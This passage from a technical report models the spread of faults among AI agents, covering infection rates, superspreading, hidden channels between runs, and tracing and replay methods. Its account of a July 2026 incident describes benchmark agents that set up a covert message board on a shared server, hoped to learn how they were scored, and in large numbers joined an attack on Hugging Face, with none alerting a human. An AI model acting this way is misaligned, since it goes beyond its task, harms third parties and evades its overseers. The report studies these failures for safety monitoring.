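| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The early values of R are based on only 19 to 30 infected agents per model. Kimi's value of 2.12 would be about 1.4 without a single agent that infected 19 others. R was also above 1 partly because the researchers arranged the schedules to keep outbreaks from dying out, so that between two and six separate files could reach every agent.

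The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. The researchers see this as a sign that the exchange of files set the pace, but the task schedule may have set it more directly. The 30 agents shared about three tasks per time step, and nearly every infected agent adopted the statement on its first task or soon after, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two times. The growth curve may therefore mostly reflect when agents got their first task.

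Across the 12 runs, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because in a finished outbreak the average infected agent infects fewer than one other. Here the average was at most 0.9, since 286 of the 318 infected agents started without a planted file. If transmissions had fallen on agents at random, about 41% would still have infected nobody, and the top fifth would have caused about 53% of transmissions. Superspreading therefore occurred, but much of the concentration would be expected by chance. There was no superspreading in Luna, where no agent infected more than three others.

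The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly, and each was the most widely read agent in its run. Being widely read did not make agents easier to infect. Among agents with at least five tasks, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the rest caught the statement.

A single file could cause most of the infections in an outbreak. One agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a file at step 5 that infected 14 readers over the next 41 steps. Including the infections those readers went on to cause, the file accounts for 22 of the 30 infections in that run. Half of all transmissions happened within three steps of a file being written, so an operator who looked only at typical delays would have missed this file.

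Files also kept outbreaks going after their readers had resisted or fallen silent. In another run, an agent read its planted file and did not adopt the statement, but three other agents later read the same file and did. Those three and the agents infected through them accounted for 25 of the 28 infections. In a third run, one chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more agents, so an operator who declared that outbreak over after 20 quiet steps would have been wrong. The researchers did not test resets, but a model with an environmental compartment predicts cases like these.

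One exposure was usually enough. Of the 286 agents that adopted the statement without starting with a planted file, 256 were infected by the first known infected file they read. This looks like simple contagion, but one agent running on Luna read six infected versions without adopting the statement. If each reading had independently carried Luna's 69% chance of adoption, this would happen about once in 1,100 cases. Some agents may therefore be consistently resistant, in which case repeated exposure adds less than 1 − (1 − q)^k implies.

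### Why workload made so little difference

If encounters limit spread, agents that receive more files should become infected more often. The researchers built the 36 smaller settings at six levels of workload, so we can test this prediction.

| Workload | Files received per agent | Agents per setting, on average | Time steps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.2 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Steady | 1.3 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
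| Busy | 2.2 | 7.5 | 14.3 |
| Dense | 2.3 | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| Very dense | 2.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Peak | 4.6 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

The share of agents infected, pooled over the four models, stayed between 61% and 73% and showed no steady trend. It was lowest at the peak level, where agents received the most files. The researchers also correlated the share infected with nine measures of the settings, including group size, the number of sharing partners and the number of readers per file. Pooled over the models, every correlation lay between −0.05 and +0.07.

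With GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the message infected at least 81% of agents at every contact level, so more contact could add little. In a well-mixed population with lasting infection or immunity, an R of 3 already leads to infection in 94% of individuals, and doubling R to 6 adds less than six percentage points. In every setting, a chain of files could in principle carry the message from its starting point to every agent, so the experiment did not test what happens when agents read too little of each other's work for the message to reach them all.

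That cannot explain the results for Luna and Kimi, where fewer than half of the agents were infected and extra contact should have raised the share. Both had their lowest share infected at the peak workload, 26% for Luna and 22% for Kimi. But the peak settings differed from the light ones in more than workload. They ran twice as long, so files received per agent rose nearly fourfold in total but only about doubled per time step, from 0.12 to 0.23. Their groups were also larger, which lowers the share infected even when the number infected stays the same. Three infected agents are half of a group of six but only 30% of a group of ten.

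At the peak level, adoption was also lower, at about 55% for both models, and only 12% to 14% of the files that clean agents read were infected. Most of the additional files were evidently clean. It is unclear why adoption fell, and the drop may have been due to chance.

Results in groups this small varied widely by chance. For Luna and Kimi, the share of agents infected ranged from none to all across settings at the same workload level. If the standard deviation between settings was about 0.35, which is plausible for such a range, the average of six settings has a standard error of 0.14, and two levels would have to differ by about 40 percentage points to be told apart reliably. The superspreading in the larger groups suggests where this variation comes from. An agent running on Luna or Kimi leaves the statement out of more than half of its files, so the spread depends heavily on whether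 the agent includes the statement in the one file that most of the group will read.

Within single models, the correlations were larger, but some were positive and others negative. With GPT-OSS-120B, the statement reached more agents in larger, longer and better-connected settings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.46. With Luna, it reached fewer agents in settings where agents had more partners, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers decline to interpret these figures because they tested 36 correlations (nine measures for each of four models), and about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

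The workload result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of contact. Saturation explains the result for two models, and the other two were tested in too few settings, which differed in too many ways. A better test would keep the people, tasks and number of steps the same and change only how many agents read each file, starting with few enough readers that R is below 1.

### Links between supposedly separate runs

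The assistants in that study shared files because their users wanted them to. Agents can also come into contact through channels that nobody intended, and then an operator may not know there is a contact rate to measure. Wu and colleagues looked for such channels in 14 ways of deploying agents for testing, using the published code and settings of 15 projects. They tested selected channels and barriers in five experiments.

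| Deployment | What separate runs shared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | A default network | Three test messages crossed from one run to another |
| Harbor | Nothing, as each project had its own network | A direct attempt to read across failed |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | A workspace for repeated attempts at one task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| WebArena with BrowserGym | Web applications and user accounts | Possible channel, not tested |
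| τ-bench, retail tasks | Nothing, as each trial loaded fresh data | The two copies stayed independent |

The shared applications in WebArena could carry faults from one run to another. If one run changes a record and nobody restores it, a later run can read the changed record even if the two runs never overlap.

In the mini-SWE-agent experiment, the researchers told the receiving run where to look and no language model took part, so the result does not show whether agents would find such a channel themselves. Once an agent finds one and leaves something there, the contact rate can jump without any change to the deployment. Wu and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's agents may have found each other in July 2026 through an undiscovered channel of this kind, through independent discovery or through common inputs.

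### The July 2026 message board

The most detailed account of that incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator, and one employee of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. They relied on AI agents for most of the analysis and had to reconstruct when many of the events happened, so the finer details are uncertain.

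From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all downloaded software from the same internal server, which did not hide users' activity from each other. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents there and left a request for help. Other agents found the request while looking through the server and replied.

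Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Only 23 more agents joined in the next three hours, when the total reached 1,953 messages. If participants had driven the growth by recruiting others, it should have sped up until few agents were left to recruit. The board probably worked as a carrier that exposed whoever searched the server, regardless of how many agents were already posting. Later increases followed the launch of further batches of agents on July 10 and 11. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

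Even so, most agents never found it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part in the board.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early on July 11, about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved. Participation climbed quickly after one agent reported a success and another confirmed it, and more agents joined between 8 and 9 a.m. UTC than in any other hour. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, more than 90% joined. The overall share understates how readily agents joined, because many of the 1,200 were not there at the time.

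These agents had read the board for hours, so 90% is also not the probability that a single contact leads to adoption. If each message about the attack had convinced only 5% of its readers, independently of the others, 45 messages would have been enough to convince 90%.

Few agents declined to take part. One recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, and another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, including one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Agents on the board occasionally restrained one another, as when one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset and dropped the idea after another vetoed it. Two events other than recovery ended the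 outbreak. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

Replacing the server had already failed once to stop agents from leaving each other messages. They had been using it for this in June, and on July 6 OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. New message boards appeared on July 8. The agent that started the main board did not know about another that had begun about five hours earlier, so the idea arose at least twice independently. With so many agents, even a rare idea is likely to occur to more than one.

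Resetting agents did not remove the posts either. Some agents' working environments crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased their recent memory but left the board unchanged. One agent came back to messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Another, with little of its budget left, posted its notes for a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer used them to organize hundreds of other agents. After July 13, another set of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had developed.

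The incident shows how quickly contact can arise among agents that are supposed to have none, but it is a poor source for estimating R. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They all had tasks from the same benchmark, and its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of those tasks are impossible to solve as intended. When METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn how their tasks were scored, while 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labor. Many of the agents therefore had the same motive before they read any messages, so the number that joined does not measure how many joined because of what they read on the board.

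## Telling spread by contact from shared causes in the data

The number of faulty agents can rise because of contact, a cause the agents share, or both. Even when contact is certainly the cause, as in an epidemic, the total may not show which side of a threshold the population is on. For example, Gandolfi and colleagues constructed two epidemics that look alike but are on opposite sides of the crossover point. Both have the group sizes and cross rates of the earlier worked example.

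| | School-driven | Community-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in schools, β₁₁ | 10 | 6 |
| Rate outside schools, β₂₂ | 2 | 2.57 |
| Crossover point for β₁₁ | 8 | 10.28 |
| Infected at the start, all outside schools | 30 per million | 5.5 per million |
| R with schools open | 2.083 | 2.100 |
| R with schools closed | 1.625 | 2.075 |
| Students' share of the infected at day 50 | 46% | 10% |

Closing schools lengthens the doubling time from 6.4 days to 11.1 in the school-driven epidemic, but only from 6.3 days to 6.4 in the community-driven one. The paper's text swaps these conclusions, calling closure basically useless in the school-driven case.

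The two curves are closer in growth rate than in level. In the linear equations, the school-driven epidemic has 1.7 times as many active cases at day 50, a lead of about five days. Health authorities that detect an unknown share of infections could not distinguish this lead from the effect of better testing. Counting students separately would reveal the difference, as long as tests detect infections equally well in both groups.

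A steady count of faulty agents is just as ambiguous. If an operator always sees about 100 of them, many combinations of seeding and contact could produce that number under the earlier formula, I = s/(1 − R).

| New seeds per infection length (s) | R | Infected agents if contact halves | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 67 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 18 | 32 |

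The last column follows from the standard result that the count has variance s/(1 − R)² when seeds arrive independently. Large swings in the count therefore suggest contact, but a shared flaw that hits many agents at once also produces them, even when R is zero.

### Why similarity looks like contagion

Social scientists have the same problem with behavior that clusters among friends. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, but they may also have become friends because both enjoy thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Holding one friend back would help keep the other from jumping only if there was some form of contagion.

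Shalizi and Thomas's proof assumes an unobserved trait that affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. A friend's past behavior is then a clue to the friend's trait and, because friends tend to be alike, to one's own. It therefore predicts one's own behavior even if neither friend influences the other. Controlling for everyone's past behavior does not remove this link, nor does assuming that all the relationships are linear. The proof builds on a 1993 result by the economist Charles Manski, who showed that researchers generally cannot tell from data on individuals and their group's average behavior how much the group influences them.

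Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties *homophily*. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats homophily and the surroundings that friends share as the two nearly universal sources of error.

One-way links do not reliably separate influence from shared causes. If Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob does not name Ann, influence should run only from Bob to Ann and leave an asymmetry in the data. But Shalizi and Thomas found such an asymmetry in a simulated network without any influence. It can appear when people who are named as friends differ systematically from those who name them. Lead agents and their subagents could also differ systematically, for instance if they run on different models.

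Agents that share a model, instructions and a task are about as similar as separate individuals can be, and the correlated errors described earlier appear without any contact. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the input of either every agent in a team or just one. Averaged over six ways of organizing a team, errors given to every agent lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. A failure of the whole team is therefore poor evidence that one agent infected the rest.

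Operators have an advantage over sociologists. Shalizi and Thomas explain that contagion is identifiable if researchers can observe either the traits that affect behavior or those that determine who links to whom. An operator who assigns links at random, or by a recorded rule, meets the second condition.

On open networks, agents or their owners choose where to post, so it is much harder to rule out that agents in the same forum were already alike. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that posts in many specialized Moltbook forums became more alike over 18 weeks. This could be mistaken for contagion, but agents that stayed for a long time did not converge. Newcomers' posts already resembled those in the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in remained active longer. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that commenting on a post did not make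 an agent's later posts more similar to it.

*MoltNet* (2026) reports that conflict is contagious within Moltbook threads, with early hostile posts leading to more conflict in later replies. A divisive topic could produce the same pattern by provoking every agent in the thread. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges the same ambiguity for Chirper.ai, another social network of AI agents, where similar neighbors may have influenced each other or may have been similar from the start.

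### Tracing who read what

Logs can record what each agent read and when, whereas the school model has only average rates of transmission within and between groups. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) turns such logs into graphs that store the exact output of one step and the input of the next. A complete log rules out contact as the cause of a fault in any agent that read no infected output. An unlogged channel, like the server in the July 2026 incident, would undermine that inference.

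Even when the log records that an agent read infected output, the agent might have made the error anyway. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a random codeword in networks of five agents and counting an agent as infected once the word appears in its output. No agent would produce the codeword on its own, so a shared flaw cannot explain its appearance. But agents may repeat a meaningless word more or less readily than they accept a false claim, so the codeword is a better measure of contact than of q.

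A trace can also mislead if base rates are ignored. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined thousands of runs that ended in unsafe actions and found that 84.9% had received the harmful content through service responses. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered the content that way by design. Likewise, if 85% of all agents read a message board, about 85% of the faulty ones will have read it even if the board has no effect.

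Many developers ask a language model to read the log and identify which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best automatic method tested identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but they would still be subject to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

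### Replaying an agent without the message

An operator can restore an agent to the moment before it read a suspect message, withhold the message and let the agent continue. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses this idea to ask whether an agent would have answered correctly without a particular piece of false content. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so one replay is not enough. If an agent makes the error in a share p₁ of replays with the message and p₀ without it, the share of its errors due to the message is

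(p₁ − p₀)/p₁

assuming that the message never prevents the error. With p₁ at 80% and p₀ at 20%, the message accounts for three-quarters of the errors.

Replay works only if the restored agent starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model. They restored 24 saved states several times each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it made all 24 match the original run. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence of a faithful replay. Operators should also replay the unedited history and compare the result with what happened originally.

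If the message has already led the agent to edit a file, deleting the message leaves the damaged file in place, so the replay has to start before the edit. Inherited files can affect how well agents do later work. In *ChainSWE*, a study cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents worked through a series of bugs. They fixed 58.9% when they started each one from a corrected repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the repository as earlier work had left it.

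Deleting a message also shortens the context, which may itself affect the agent. A better comparison is to replace the message with a neutral one of the same length and from the same apparent source. In another experiment they cite, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. This strengthens the earlier doubt about RogueHandoff-20, where the unsafe work appeared as the agent's own history.

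Replay can also misassign blame when an error has several causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) considers a failure that occurs only if two steps go wrong. Changing either step prevents it, so each looks fully responsible and the total blame is about twice the effect. The same double counting would occur in complex contagion if an agent adopts a claim only after hearing it from two colleagues. If one message is enough and the agent received two, deleting either one alone has no effect, so neither sender seems to have infected it. Shah's remedy is to test many combinations of steps and average each step's contribution, which splits the blame about equally in the paper's example but requires many more replays.

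Collections of failures with known causes are useful for testing these methods but not for measuring q. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such collection, Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. It was built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. Errors that the agents caught or ignored are therefore missing, so adoption would look close to certain in this data.

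### Removing links at random

Cutting links between agents shows how contact affects a whole team, including agents further downstream. The links to cut should be chosen at random, because if an operator cuts off agents that already look unreliable, the agents still connected will do better. It is also better to compare whole teams than agents within one team, since cutting one agent's link can change what all the others read.

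Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, blocked one link at a time, kept the agents, their prompts and all the other links the same, and ran each version of the network five times. In a separate test, they removed between 5% and 80% of links at random, and accuracy usually fell. Links carry correct information as well as faults, so agents with fewer links may make more errors themselves even while they pass on fewer. Counting a particular fault is therefore a better way to measure spread than counting all wrong answers.

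Their method also sets negative contributions to zero, because it is meant to find useful links. A link that lowers accuracy gets the same score as one that has no effect, so the scores cannot show which links spread errors.

Other routes to an agent can hide the effect of a link. Suppose two links each have an independent 50% chance of convincing an agent of a claim. The agent adopts the claim 75% of the time with both links and 50% of the time with one. Removing either link alone lowers adoption by 25 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 75, more than the 50 points that the separate effects add up to. The earlier experiment with grok-4.3 avoided this problem by changing the number of links for the whole team, but it does not show which link mattered.

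### Changing the contact rate while the task stays the same

The best example of this design is a recent version of an experiment on how songs become popular. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from the same list of 48, based on titles and lyrics. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had chosen. Sixteen separate groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far within their own group.

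A taste shared by all agents pushes every group towards the same songs, whereas contagion can amplify accidental early choices, which differ from group to group. Disagreement between groups was close to zero when agents chose independently and rose for all 13 models when agents could see the counts. In the eight groups per model where agents also saw the songs listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the independent recommendations did for every model.

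This is strong evidence of contagion, but the method would miss contagion that leads every group to the same result, such as a false claim that always infects everyone. Agents in this experiment also acted only once and never recovered, so the results can't be used to estimate R.

Preventing agents from talking can remove other causes of change besides contact, because agents that talk also generate text, reconsider and build up memories, while idle agents do not. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested for this with groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. After 30 rounds of conversation, the agents' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted 0.92 points more than those of idle agents in one scenario and 0.91 points more in the other. The answers of agents that made the same number of model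 calls alone shifted 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of idle agents. About three-quarters of the apparent effect of interaction therefore occurred without contact, and the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues counted each group of eight agents as one observation, because agents that have talked to each other are no longer independent. Counting each agent separately would make the results look more certain than they are. Soffer and colleagues scripted the peers' answers instead of having live agents interact. This keeps the pressure on each model the same but leaves out the feedback that makes an outbreak grow.

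With steady seeding, tests at several low contact rates can locate the invasion threshold without crossing it. If R is proportional to the contact rate c and reaches 1 at c*, then I = s/(1 − c/c*), and therefore

1/I = (1 − c/c*)/s

A graph of 1/I against the contact rate c is a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold. Suppose a deployment has 20 infected agents when there is no contact, 25 at two readers per hour and 33 at four. The values of 1/I are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, so the estimated threshold is ten readers per hour. The method fails if contact also changes seeding or recovery, for example because colleagues supply correct information. Complex contagion would bend the line downwards at higher contact rates, so the true threshold would be lower than the estimate.

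### Estimating R from traced infections

If logs and replays show which agent infected which, R can be estimated as the average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect. In a growing outbreak, this average should cover only agents infected early, while nearly all others were clean. Over all infected agents in a finished outbreak, the average equals the share of infections due to contact, which is below one whatever R is. With steady seeding and R below 1, that share does approach R.

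The operator also has to follow these agents for long enough. If infections end at a constant rate and the log covers each agent for T average infection lengths after it was infected, the expected estimate is

R(1 − e^(−T))

With T = 1, the log captures only 63% of transmissions, so an R of 1.5 is estimated as 0.95. If agents leave infected files behind, the log has to run until agents stop reading them.

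In small groups, clean agents soon run out, so each infected agent causes fewer new infections. Dividing the estimate by the share of readers that were still clean corrects for this on average.

Uneven spread makes the estimate much less precise. With the dispersion parameter k introduced earlier, the number of infections per agent has variance R + R²/k, so for n traced agents

standard error = √((R + R²/k)/n)

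Runs that end too soon only partly explain a low k. In the larger groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents infected by step 30 had at least 20 more steps in which to infect others, yet 43% of them infected nobody, and the top fifth caused 62% of their combined transmissions. A small sample may also miss all the large spreaders. If one agent in 20 is a large spreader, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

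An invented example shows how these problems combine. A deployment's agents all run on one model, and some of them start using the same wrong exchange rate. The operator traces the first ten infected agents for eight hours each and finds that 16 agents used the wrong rate after reading output from these ten. When the operator replays the 16 cases without that output, four of the agents still use the wrong rate. The ten agents therefore caused 12 infections, with individual counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 7. Infections last four hours on average, so eight hours of tracing should capture 86% of transmissions. Of the agents that read the output, 10% already had the fault.

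| Stage | Estimate of R |
|---|---|
| All 16 agents that read the output and then used the wrong rate | 1.6 |
| Without the four that would have used it anyway | 1.2 |
| Corrected for the eight-hour limit | 1.4 |
| Corrected for readers that already had the fault | 1.5 |

The final estimate is close to the initial one only because the errors nearly cancel. One agent caused seven of the 12 infections, and without it the final estimate would be 0.7. Bootstrapping (repeatedly drawing ten agents from the ten with replacement) gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.5 after the corrections, so the operator cannot tell whether the deployment is above the threshold.

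The spread in the example corresponds to a k of about 0.4. At that value, distinguishing an R of 1.5 from 1 would take about 110 traced agents, compared with 23 if transmissions were distributed randomly among agents. Those agents should come from several separate outbreaks, since agents in the same outbreak share a fault, a set of readers and often a task.
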